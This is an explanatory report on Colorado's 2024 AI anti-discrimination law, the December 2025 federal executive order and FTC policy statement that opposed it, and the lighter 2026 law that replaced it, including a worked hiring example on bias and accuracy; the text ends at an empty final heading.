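# Colorado's AI Act and the December 2025 Executive Order Against State AI Laws

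## What did Colorado's 2024 law require, and why was it disputed before Washington named it?

In May 2024 Colorado enacted Senate Bill 24-205, the Colorado AI Act, the first broad state law in the United States against discrimination by artificial intelligence systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. On 11 December 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed federal agencies to oppose state AI laws and cited Colorado's as its example. Colorado repealed and replaced the Act in May 2026, while a federal lawsuit against it was pending. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), the repeal came only weeks before the Act would have taken effect.

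Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the state senate, designed the law, drawing on a Connecticut bill that failed the same year. Consumer advocates argued that AI was already discriminating in background checks, résumé screening and car insurance pricing, The Colorado Sun (2024) reported. Existing civil rights law covered much of this in principle, but people rejected by a company rarely know that software played a part in the decision, and the company may not know whether its software treats groups differently. Most of the Act's duties were to check for such differences and to tell people when software was used.

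### What the Act covered

The Act applied to AI systems it classed as "high-risk" because of how they were used. A system was high-risk if it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in making one. A consequential decision was one that materially affected a Colorado resident's access to, or the cost or terms of, education, employment, lending and other financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. A system was a substantial factor if its output assisted in the decision and could change it. An employer who consulted an AI ranking of candidates was therefore using a high-risk system even if he made the final choice himself.

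The law excluded tools for narrow procedural tasks. It also excluded a list of everyday technologies, including spreadsheets, calculators and spam filters, unless they became a substantial factor in a consequential decision.

The Act aimed to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defines this as any condition in which using an AI system leads to "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disadvantages a person or group because of a protected characteristic. The protected characteristics are age, colour, disability, ethnicity, genetic information, limited proficiency in English, national origin, race, religion, reproductive health, sex, veteran status, and membership of any other class that state or federal law protects.

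The Act's definition of algorithmic discrimination included the word "impact", so it covered disparate impact, where a rule or tool that is neutral on its face has markedly worse results for one group, whether or not anyone intended it. The word "unlawful" narrowed the definition. On a plain reading, a gap between groups counted as algorithmic discrimination only if existing law already forbade it.

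The definition also exempted a company's use of a system solely to test itself for discrimination. Another exemption covered use solely for "expanding an applicant, customer, or participant pool to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". A lender, for example, could have used a model to find neighbourhoods where few people had ever applied, then advertised there. But the exemption refers to expanding the pool, and does not obviously cover a model that then chose among the applicants.

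The Act required both developers (the companies that build AI systems) and deployers (the companies that use them on people) to use reasonable care to keep their systems from causing algorithmic discrimination, where they knew of the risk or could reasonably have foreseen it. Reasonable care, a standard from negligence law, means taking sensible precautions, so a bad result does not by itself prove a breach. A company that had complied with the Act's more specific requirements would have been presumed to have used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

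### One loan application

Suppose a lender with 200 employees licenses a credit-scoring model from a software company. The lender is not a bank or credit union; the law counted those as compliant if their examiners already held them to equivalent rules. A woman in Pueblo applies for a car loan, the model gives her a low score, and the lender refuses her.

Before any of this, the software company would have had to give the lender documentation on the type of data behind the model, its known limitations, how the company had tested it for discrimination, and how staff should use and monitor the scores. The lender would have needed a risk management policy that was reasonable in light of a recognised standard, such as the AI framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. It would also have needed a written impact assessment covering the system's purpose, its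 inputs and outputs, the metrics used to judge it, any foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination, and the steps taken against that risk. The lender would have had to redo the assessment every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification. A company with fewer than 50 full-time employees could have skipped both the policy and the assessment if, among other conditions, it did not train the model on its own data, but it would still have owed its customers reasonable care and the notices.

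Before deciding, the lender had to tell the applicant that an AI system would play a part, what the system was for and how to contact the lender. After refusing her, it had to give the principal reasons, including how far and in what way the model contributed, what type of data the model processed and where the data came from. If the file showed a default on a loan she had repaid, she could correct it. She could also appeal, and a human had to review the appeal if that was technically feasible. The refusal itself gave her these rights, so she needed no evidence of discrimination.

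If the lender's annual review then showed that the model was unlawfully turning down applicants of one ethnicity, the lender had 90 days from the discovery to notify the attorney general. If the lender also sent the software company a credible report, that company had 90 days to warn the attorney general and every other known user of the model.

The woman in Pueblo could not have sued under the Act because only the attorney general could enforce it, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation, according to The Colorado Sun (2025). A company had a defence if it found and fixed the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review and otherwise followed a recognised risk framework. The Act did not change her claims under older anti-discrimination laws.

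### A law its own signatories wanted to change

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the bill on 17 May 2024 despite reservations, which he explained in a letter to legislators. He called it a "complex compliance regime" and urged them to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, Pluribus News reported in *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*. He feared that states would regulate "in a patchwork across the country". He also objected that the law regulated results "regardless of intent", according to Colorado Newsline's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations*. He told reporters that the start date of 1 February 2026 left ample time for improvements.

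Industry's complaints were mostly about breadth and cost. The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, told Polis that the definition of AI could describe all software. It objected to the appeals too. A consumer cannot tell whether discrimination lay behind a refusal, so people would appeal decisions "simply because it was adverse". That is a fair reading of the text, as the loan example shows, though whether appeals would have swamped companies is a guess that nobody ever got to test. A week after the signing a group of trade associations complained in AFSA's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024) that the "overwhelming majority of our concerns remain unaddressed" and warned of harm to AI startups. (AFSA is the American Financial Services Association, a lenders' group.)

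Consumer advocates defended the law without much enthusiasm. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, told The Colorado Sun that the enforcement provisions were very weak, the small-business exemption was far too broad, and the trade-secret protection was open to abuse. He still thought the bill was "as good as I could hope for", given that he said it originated in model legislation from Workday, a human resources technology company. Workday said it had engaged with lawmakers in Connecticut and other states but not in Colorado. It still congratulated Polis on the law, so the technology industry was not united against it.

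In June 2024, within a month of the signing, Polis, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser jointly set out the revisions they wanted. The Gazette's *Gov. Polis convenes new working group to address Colorado's lingering AI law* (2025) lists them: narrowing the definition of AI, shifting the burden from small deployers to developers, replacing advance disclosure with ordinary enforcement after the fact, and tying the consumer's right of appeal to the attorney general's power to investigate. Those changes would have removed much of what the lender in the example had to do. So the governor, the sponsor and the only official who could enforce the Act had all committed to loosening it eighteen months before the executive order. Their list did not include the order's later charge that the law might force AI models to produce false results.

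A working group of 26 people, including lobbyists and four legislators, spent the second half of 2024 discussing changes to the law and reported more disagreement than agreement. Rodriguez then introduced Senate Bill 25-318 on 28 April 2025, about ten days before the session ended. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery noted in *Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law* that the bill would have removed the duty of reasonable care. It would also have postponed the most demanding requirements until 2027 and raised the small-business threshold from 50 workers to 100.

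Industry still opposed the bill. At the committee hearing on 5 May, covered by The Colorado Sun (2025), the head of the Colorado Bankers Association said that new wording in the bill would bring every approved or declined card transaction under the law. Union lobbyist Kjersten Forseth of the Colorado AFL-CIO said that industry had been given "90% of what they wanted" and that technology companies could not agree among themselves. Rodriguez asked the committee to shelve his own bill, which it did by five votes to two. The same day, Polis, Weiser and four other prominent Democrats wrote to legislators, urging them to delay the law until January 2027. The following night, an attempt in the House to delay the start until 2027 also failed, as The Sum & Substance reported in *Late-night legislative drama attempts to extend deadline for implementation of artificial-intelligence regulations*.

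### The federal alternative

Polis had wanted a national rule from the start. The legal route to one is preemption, in which valid federal law displaces conflicting state law under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution. Congress can preempt state law expressly in a statute ("no state may regulate X"). A court can also infer preemption where a company cannot obey both laws, where the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do, or where Congress has regulated a field so fully that it left the states no room. Federal agencies can preempt state law through regulations, but only within powers that Congress has given them. A president's order to his own agencies is not a law that preempts state law. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, a Republican, said shortly before Trump signed the order that Congress could preempt the states but an executive order could not.

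In 2025 Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but Congress did not enact one. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, reports that Polis publicly supported the proposal while 40 attorneys general, including Colorado's, opposed it. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tried to put a moratorium into that summer's budget bill, but the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1. Another attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed in early December, as Colorado Politics reported in *Trump targets Colorado AI law with executive order*. Congress had still passed no law regulating AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Lattof, 2026), a nonpartisan brief for Colorado's legislators, so there was no federal AI statute that might have preempted Colorado's law by implication.

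### The August delay and the second working group

With no help from Congress, Polis put the Act on the agenda of an August 2025 special session, which he had called mainly to close a $750 million hole in the state budget. Cost had also become an argument within the government. According to Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect*, the state's budget director thought compliance could cost Colorado itself $2.5 million to $5 million a year, and Polis put the figure as high as $6 million. On the session's first day, a senate committee killed a Republican bill to repeal the Act, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-008* (2025). The Democratic majority was willing to rewrite the law but not to repeal it.

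By Sunday 24 August they believed they had a deal. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that it fell apart on Monday morning, mainly over how liable developers and deployers should each be when their technology led to discrimination. In the loan example, the question was how liable the software company would be if the lender's refusals proved discriminatory. Rodriguez said that business, consumer advocates, labour and educators had come together but "big tech" had balked at the liability. He then cut his bill to a single change, which moved the law's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. It passed the House by 48 to 14 and the Senate by 29 to 3, and almost all the votes against came from Democrats who wanted no delay. Polis signed it on 28 August.

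On 13 October Polis convened a second working group, this time without legislators or lobbyists. It had a professional facilitator and 19 voting members, only five of whom had served on the first group. "Colorado should not go it alone," Polis wrote in his letter to the members, asking them to look at other states' laws and stay in line with national standards. Business and technology groups were often on one side and civil rights and labour groups on the other, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026). Loren Furman, the president of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, who had also served on the first group, was optimistic about the smaller group but called its schedule "aggressive". She said she would support delaying the law again if the group failed.

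## What did the executive order say against Colorado's law, and does the charge hold?

Trump's executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), makes three complaints about state AI laws. The first is that they create "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", which makes compliance harder, especially for start-ups. The second is that they increasingly require companies to "embed ideological bias within models". The third is that they sometimes regulate beyond state borders, which burdens interstate commerce.

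The order mentions Colorado only as the example for its second complaint. It says the state's ban on algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results", because companies would have to avoid "differential treatment or impact", a phrase the order quotes. The order names no other state law. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Charlie Bullock, 2025) notes that a draft leaked in November also attacked a California transparency law for developers of the most advanced models, but the White House cut that passage.

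Polis had himself complained about a patchwork of state laws when he signed the Act. The charge that the Act could force AI models to produce false results was new, and it rests on a shortened quotation. The Act's definition reads "unlawful differential treatment or impact", but the order leaves out "unlawful". Without that word, any gap between groups would count, and a company could be sure of complying only by making its results equal. The order also omits that the Act's main duty was to use reasonable care, not to guarantee an outcome.

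Later sections of the order direct agencies to look for state laws that require models to alter their "truthful outputs". The order does not define the phrase, but in context it means whatever a model would output if no state law led its maker to change it. The phrase therefore assumes that the unaltered output is true.

### The tools and their deadlines

| Who | Task | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
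| Attorney General | Set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws, including any that alter truthful outputs or compel unconstitutional disclosures | 11 March 2026 |
| Commerce Department | Make states with listed laws ineligible for BEAD non-deployment funds, as far as federal law allows | 11 March 2026 |
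| All agencies | Consider denying discretionary grants to states with such laws unless they agree not to enforce them | None |
| Federal Communications Commission | Open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws | 90 days after the Commerce list |
| Federal Trade Commission | Explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that alter truthful outputs | 11 March 2026 |
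| White House advisers on AI and science | Draft a bill for Congress to preempt conflicting state laws | None |

The draft bill must not override state laws on child safety, on data centres and computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on state governments' own purchase and use of AI. The advisers may exempt other topics. These exceptions apply only to the bill, and Bullock pointed out that the task force could still sue over a child safety law.

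None of these steps overrides a state law just because the president orders it, and Bullock observed that the order does not purport to preempt anything. The task force still has to persuade a judge, the draft bill has to pass Congress, and the agencies have only the powers Congress has already given them.

Bullock thought the task force had weak legal arguments. The order suggests suing on the ground that state laws burden interstate commerce. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) the Supreme Court held that a state law generally survives that objection unless it deliberately favours local businesses over outsiders, and Colorado's Act did not. Under an older test, from 1970, courts consider whether the burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits, but Bullock doubted that judges would use it to overrule a legislature's view of what its residents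 need. Few existing federal regulations covered AI, so there was little for state laws to conflict with, and companies could have brought such cases without the Justice Department's help.

The funding conditions seemed more powerful to Bullock, because a state that fears losing its grants may drop a law without any court ruling on it. Bullock cited an estimate that the broadband programme's non-deployment money came to more than $21 billion nationally.

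### A hiring tool that recommends 40 and 24

Whether an anti-discrimination law forces a model to produce false results depends on why the model treats groups differently. Suppose an employer buys a tool that predicts which applicants will do a job well. The tool was trained on supervisors' ratings of past employees. It recommends 40 of 100 applicants from group A and 24 of 100 from group B.

Group B's rate is 0.6 of group A's (24 divided by 40). Since 1978, federal guidelines have treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible disparate impact. This threshold is a rule of thumb for deciding which hiring methods to examine more closely, and falling below it does not prove a violation. If group A's results stayed the same, the tool would have to recommend 32 people from group B to reach 0.8, and 40 to make the rates equal.

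Now suppose that 40 people in each group would do the job well, but supervisors used to mark down good workers from group B. The tool was trained on those ratings, so it recommends only 24 of the 40 good applicants from group B. It is wrong about 16 of the 200 applicants, which makes it 92% accurate. If its maker corrects the ratings perfectly and retrains it, the tool will recommend 40 people from each group and make no mistakes.

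Suppose instead that the ratings were sound, and only 24 people in group B would do the job well, perhaps because fewer of them have done similar work before. Then the original tool was right about everyone. If its maker forces it to recommend 40 people from group B, 16 will do badly, and accuracy will fall from 100% to 92%. Recommending 32 would still add eight mistakes.

The order's charge fits the employer with sound ratings, but its critics usually have the other employer in mind. In comments to the Federal Trade Commission, the American Civil Liberties Union called the choice between accuracy and non-discrimination a "false dichotomy". The ACLU (2026) gave the example of a LinkedIn algorithm that promoted men over women because men hunted for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. Correcting that would make the tool more accurate. In *Proposed Policy Would Create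 Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center also objects to the idea that removing bias makes a system less accurate. But sometimes it does, as the second version of the employer example shows.

The figures 40 and 24 are the same in both versions, so nobody can use them to tell the two employers apart. Doing that requires evidence from outside the ratings, such as sales, error rates or how long people stayed. That evidence is still incomplete, because the employer never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done.

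### Which correction did the Act demand?

Colorado's law counts a differential impact as algorithmic discrimination only if it is unlawful, a word the order left out. Under Title VII of the federal Civil Rights Act, an employer whose selection method has a disparate impact can defend it by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. An employer whose tool copies biased ratings would struggle to show that. The resulting gap between groups would probably be unlawful, so it would count as algorithmic discrimination. Reasonable care would mean looking for the fault and fixing it, which would make the tool more accurate.

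The employer with sound ratings has a good defence, because its scores predict performance. It could still lose if someone pointed to an equally useful method with a smaller gap and it refused to switch. Otherwise its gap is lawful and falls outside the Act's definition. The employer also could not simply have raised group B to 40, because since 1991 federal law has forbidden employers to adjust the scores of employment tests, or to use different cut-offs, according to race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer that did so would have committed unlawful differential treatment, which Colorado's Act also covered. In hiring at least, the Act therefore treated the remedy that the order warned of as a violation.

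The order's argument about caution is stronger. A company often cannot be sure which version of the example applies to it. Proving that a score is related to the job costs money, and a mistake could bring a fine. A nervous vendor might decide that narrowing every gap, lawful or not, was the cheapest way to protect itself. The Act tied its presumption of reasonable care to testing, documentation and notices, with no target ratio to meet, which reduced that pressure but did not remove it. A strained reading of the Act would also apply "unlawful" only to "differential treatment", so that any worse impact would count. No court ruled on that reading, and because the Act never took effect, nobody could observe how companies would have behaved under it.

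Whether the charge holds also depends on what a company changes. A score that gives an applicant a 62% chance of doing well is a prediction, which can be accurate or inaccurate, while the employer's rule that it will interview everyone above 60% is a decision. If the employer lowers the bar to 50% for all applicants, it may interview proportionally more of group B, though it will also have more interviews to hold and more weak candidates among them. The scores stay the same, so the change adds nothing false to the model. Retraining the tool or removing one of its inputs does change the predictions, for better or worse depending on what information that input provided. A new cut-off also changes the output of tools that report only "recommend" or "reject", but a recommendation depends on how many people the employer wants to see, so it is not true or false in the way a forecast is.

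The charge therefore misstates what the 2024 Act required, though it is more plausible as a warning about what frightened companies might have done.

### The Federal Trade Commission's version

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, gave the fullest official statement of the argument on 1 July 2026, almost four months after the order's deadline. It voted 2–0 to seek public comment on a proposed policy statement. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) said that Colorado's law "appears to coerce companies into altering the output of their AI models" to serve the state's ideological objectives.

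The argument starts from Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choices. According to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the FTC reasons that AI companies have told the public, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems give the best output reasonably achievable. Its evidence includes marketing by Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) quotes this marketing, in which Anthropic called its model Claude "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI called Grok a "truth-seeking AI companion". The FTC also cites a figure that users accept more than 90% of AI outputs without checking them.

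The FTC thinks a company is probably deceiving users if it then steers its system towards some other goal without telling them. The FTC's example is a developer who secretly trains a model to correct supposed "historical injustices" in the facts. Errors caused by the limits of the technology do not count as deception. The company's motive makes no difference, so wanting to obey state law is no defence.

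The theory has some force when applied to the hiring tool. If a vendor quietly equalised its recommendations while advertising that it found the best candidates, an employer with sound ratings would get worse hires than it had paid for and could fairly complain. But if the ratings were biased, correcting them would make the vendor's advertising truer. Distinguishing these cases requires a standard of accuracy, and *A view from DC*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that the FTC's "truth and accuracy" could mean fidelity to the training data, however skewed, or fidelity to the world. Under the first meaning, the tool would count as accurate even though it missed 16 good workers.

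The FTC accepts that a company can change what consumers expect by disclosing its aims. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) explains that the notice would have to be prominent and persistent enough to change what customers, or the people they use the system on, actually expect, so a line in the terms of service would not be enough. It is unclear whether it would be enough for a vendor to say that its product complies with anti-discrimination law.

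Critics dispute that consumers are surprised when companies obey such a law. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) argues that a reasonable consumer expects companies to follow the law. It cites a poll, published by a civil rights coalition, in which 75% of respondents wanted companies to prove that AI used for jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate. Wanting this is not quite the same as expecting it. The ACLU makes a neater argument from the FTC's own draft, which concedes that consumers do not expect output that the First Amendment clearly fails to protect. The ACLU argues that discriminatory hiring decisions are conduct, not protected speech. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other groups objected that the FTC had not cited one documented case of a company deceiving a consumer by complying with a state AI law. Such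 a case was unlikely in Colorado, because neither version of its law had taken effect.

Even some critics of the Colorado law gave the order only qualified support. The libertarian Cato Institute agreed that state AI laws threaten free speech but urged the FTC to show restraint with its Section 5 powers.

### Does Section 5 displace Colorado's law?

The FTC admits that the Federal Trade Commission Act does not expressly preempt state law. It relies on implied preemption, arguing that a state law that requires a company to deceive its customers conflicts with Section 5 and must give way. EPIC replies that an agency cannot preempt state law by issuing a policy statement. That is correct, but the FTC's theory is that the Act already preempts such laws and the statement only explains how. A court would have to decide whether the Act does preempt them.

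Disclosure is a problem for the theory. In *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, Kevin Moriarty (2026) argued that a company could have obeyed both laws by telling customers how it had complied with Colorado's. Moriarty advised Lina Khan, the FTC's chair under President Biden, and is not a neutral observer, but his point follows from the FTC's own account of disclosure. Colorado's Act itself required some of this disclosure, in the documentation that developers had to give deployers.

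The remaining argument is that the state law is an obstacle to what Congress wanted from Section 5. Arnold & Porter suggested the FTC might argue that liability pushes developers to alter outputs in ways that are hard to disclose fully, making hidden distortion more likely. According to Moriarty, the Supreme Court has narrowed this kind of preemption, and the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called it "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general. The draft states that state law gives way "to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", but does not quite assert that Colorado's law conflicts with one.

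Federal law also creates this pressure. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California let a man rejected for more than a hundred jobs pursue disparate-impact claims against Workday, whose software had screened his applications. If the fear of such claims leads vendors to distort their results, Title VII does so in every state, and Section 5 cannot preempt another federal statute.

The FTC has also used Section 5 in the opposite direction, acting in 2023 against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over a facial recognition system. According to EPIC, the agency found substantial injury to consumers, especially women and Black, Asian and Latino people, and faulted the company for failing to test the system's accuracy. EPIC concludes that discrimination by algorithm is probably an unfair practice under Section 5 because it causes serious harm that people cannot reasonably avoid and that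 no benefit outweighs. If FTC commissioners agreed with EPIC, a company that ignored Colorado's law would be at greater risk of FTC action than one that followed it.

By July 2026 Colorado had replaced the 2024 Act with a lighter law. In a footnote to its draft, the FTC acknowledges that the state "materially revised" the statute but says the new version "poses many of the same concerns", as PPC Land reported. The main concern is that an AI company could still be liable when its customers use its product to discriminate. But Moriarty reads the 2026 Act as judging bias by existing federal and state civil rights laws. If so, the FTC's remaining objection is largely to those laws, which applied to hiring and lending long before Colorado legislated on AI.

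The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register as a proposal on 7 July, and comments closed on 31 July. As of early December 2026, the agency does not appear to have finalized it.

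## How did Colorado's officials respond, and did the order cause the repeal?

Colorado's leading Democrats objected to the order or questioned its force, but few defended the law as it stood. Attorney General Phil Weiser objected to a leaked draft before Trump signed the order. In a letter to the leaders of both parties in Congress on 25 November 2025 (*Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress*), he wrote that he was "dismayed" by the draft's threat to withhold money from Colorado. He called such pressure "unlawful and unconstitutional" and promised to go to court if the administration adopted the draft. He also granted that the 2024 Act had "much room for improvement" and said he had asked legislators to revise it.

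Weiser wrote that Congress could properly override state AI laws if the federal standard was robust and state attorneys general could enforce it, but he opposed overriding state laws without replacing them. In May 2025, he and three other attorneys general had led the 40-member protest against the proposed moratorium, according to the Colorado Attorney General's Office (2025).

After Trump signed the order, Weiser said Colorado would challenge it in court, according to KUNC's *Trump cites Colorado in new executive order* (2025). He does not appear to have done so.

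Polis responded on 12 December, the day after the signing, by criticizing Congress. "The longer Congress dithers, the more patchwork approach we will see," he told Colorado Politics through a spokesperson. He wanted a national law with "important consumer protections". Colorado Politics also paraphrased him as saying that his working group was trying to agree on a bill for 2026, both to avoid losing federal broadband money and to find an approach that suited Colorado. This is the most direct link any of the main figures drew between the order's threats and the rewriting of the law.

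The law's sponsors were more defiant. Rodriguez called Trump's mention of his bill "a feather in my cap, I guess". He doubted that a president could override state law and predicted lawsuits. Representative Brianna Titone, a Democrat who had sponsored the Act in the House, called the order "a bunch of hot air" in Westword's *States Will Keep Pushing AI Laws Despite Trump's Efforts to Stop Them*. But she was already planning a bill to amend the Act before it took effect. Jason Hopfer, a lobbyist for local AI companies, said Colorado needed "to defend a law that works, not one that doesn't".

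One Colorado official tried to help carry out the order. Gabe Evans, a Republican who represents the state's eighth district in Congress, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 19 February 2026 with Nick Langworthy of New York. Evans (2026) urged the department to include the 2024 Act in its report on state AI laws. He described the August delay as an admission that the law was not ready, and cited an untested estimate from the Common Sense Institute, a Colorado think tank, that the law could mean 40,000 fewer jobs by 2030. He also quoted Polis's statement that a strong national policy "that supersedes state law would be the best course of action".

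### From a private deal to a new law

Polis's working group met privately from October and released its proposal on 17 March 2026. Polis announced that the agreement was unanimous. Titone thought the proposal was a good place to start but said members had attached "many caveats" to their yes votes, according to KUNC's *AI policy group makes recommendations* (2026).

The group had solved the liability problem that sank the August 2025 deal. That deal would have made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable, so a victim of discrimination could have recovered full damages from either. The new proposal divided liability according to each company's share of the fault, and exempted a developer whose customer had used the system in a way the developer never intended or advertised. The Sum & Substance reported two other concessions to business. Companies would have to offer human review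 of a decision only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and they would have 90 days to fix a violation before facing penalties.

Rodriguez introduced Senate Bill 26-189 on 1 May, less than two weeks before the session ended. *'Massive amounts of money' doomed Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that the bill was virtually identical to the group's draft, except for the time allowed to fix violations. Rodriguez cut that time from 90 days to 60 and made the provision expire in 2030. He had also tried privately to bring back impact assessments, but gave up because they might have broken the deal. He said venture capitalists and startups objected to them most, according to the Miami Herald's *After two years of struggle, lawmakers are poised to rewrite* (2026).

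The committee approved the bill 5–0 at its first hearing, on 5 May. The Sum & Substance's *Once-controversial AI regulatory bill gets unanimous backing in first committee* (2026) noted that nobody testified against it, though many people wanted changes. Unions wanted to restore the risk analyses and remove the 60-day grace period, while a startup group wanted to make the grace period permanent. Members of the working group pleaded with legislators not to change the text, and the legislators made few changes.

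According to the Colorado General Assembly's record, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the Senate passed the bill 34 to 1 on 7 May, the House passed it with changes 57 to 6 on 9 May, and the Senate accepted those changes 34 to 1 on 12 May. Polis signed the bill on 14 May. Its co-sponsors included Senate Republican leader Cleave Simpson and Republican senator Mark Baisley, who had mocked the 2024 Act in February for driving the AI industry out of the state.

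### What went and what stayed

The new law replaces the term "high-risk artificial intelligence system" with "automated decision-making technology", which means any technology that processes personal data and computes an output used in a decision about someone. Arnold & Porter noted that this covers more technology than before, including simple scoring formulas not normally considered AI. But the law covers fewer decisions, because it drops legal services from the list and has longer exclusions. The system must also "materially influence" the decision, meaning its output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor.

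The table compares the main duties in the 2024 Act with those in Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

| Duty | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prevent discrimination | Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | No separate duty; existing state discrimination law applies |
| Risk management policy | Required of deployers | None |
| Impact assessment | Every year and after substantial modifications | None |
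| Report discovered discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
| Developer's documentation for deployers | Data, limitations, use and testing for discrimination | Data, limitations, use and human review |
| Notice before the decision | The system's role and purpose, and a contact | The system's use, and how to learn more; a prominent posting or link is enough |
| Explanation of a refusal | Principal reasons, with the type and source of data | The system's role, within 30 days; type and source of data on request |
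| Correction of wrong data | Yes | Yes, but not of scores, predictions or opinions |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable, by a trained person who can overrule the system |

The woman in Pueblo who was refused a car loan would keep some of her rights under the 2026 Act. Her lender would have to tell her that a model played a part in the decision, and she could correct the false record of a default and ask for a human to review the decision. Colorado law would no longer require the lender to give her the principal reasons for the refusal, but federal credit law already requires lenders to give reasons. Most rejected job applicants have no equivalent federal right, so they lose more from the change.

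The bigger loss is that the lender no longer has to look for or report patterns that no single applicant can see, such as its model unlawfully turning down people of one ethnicity. Someone who finds out can still bring a claim under older anti-discrimination law, and a court would divide the fault between the lender and the software company. The Act also voids contract terms that shift a company's liability for its own discrimination onto the other party, which protects a small lender from a large supplier's standard terms.

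At the signing, Senate President James Coleman, another of the bill's sponsors, said he had applied for a job under the name Rashad and heard nothing. Two weeks later he applied for the same job as James and got it, he told CBS News in *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). If software had rejected the first application, the 2026 Act would entitle him to a notice and perhaps human review, but it would not require anyone to test whether the software treated the two names differently.

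Several industries avoid most of these limited duties. The Act largely exempts health care organisations covered by federal privacy law, except when they make employment decisions, and it treats insurers subject to Colorado's existing insurance rules on algorithms as compliant. Rodriguez called the bill "more of a notice bill" in KUNC's *Colorado's AI compromise would drop requirement that companies explain how their technology works* (2026). On 5 May, he described it to the committee as "whittled down to no testing, no requirements".

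### The attorney general's rules

The 2026 Act requires the attorney general to adopt rules by 1 January 2027, the day its main duties take effect. The rules must specify what a company has to tell someone after a refusal and how correction and human review work. They may also define when software materially influences a decision, which determines whether the Act applies.

Weiser's office published a first draft on 11 August 2026. According to Byte Back (2026), the draft set detailed standards for all of these and extended obligations to "midstream" developers. The office took a first round of comments until 4 September and issued an interim draft on 6 October, before a public hearing on 26 October.

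The US Chamber of Commerce thought the interim draft was an improvement but still went beyond the statute. Its main objection, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), was to the draft's test for when software is presumed to have materially influenced a decision. The presumption applies if the software's output was about the person, the decision-maker looked at the output and the outcome agreed with it. A company can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information.

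Suppose a recruiter reads an application, sees that the software recommends rejection, and rejects the applicant. The recruiter may have followed the software or reached the same view alone. The Chamber says the draft "conflates correlation with causation" by presuming that the recruiter followed the software. That criticism of the presumption is correct, but somebody has to bear the burden of proof, and the employer can at least keep records, while the rejected applicant has no way to know what the recruiter was thinking.

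The Chamber's complaint about data sources is easier to sympathise with. The draft would require companies to name each source of personal data, including particular data brokers, courts and schools, and would presume that they know where their suppliers got the data. A large employer might have to trace data through several companies it has no contract with.

Timing was the other main complaint. The Chamber wanted at least twelve months between the final rules and when companies' duties began. Weiser's office offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted, and the Chamber noted that this promise was not binding. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that technology and banking groups at the hearing also asked for more time to comply. The same day, EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

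Weiser does not appear to have adopted final rules as of early December 2026. Term limits require him to leave office in January, so his successor will enforce the Act. The legislature gave the department $46,190 for the first year of the work, assuming it would need less than half of one additional employee. At the May hearing, Jed Brown, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, warned that the office lacked the resources to handle violations on the scale he expected. He recommended letting people sue for themselves, but the Act does not allow this.

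### How much did the order matter?

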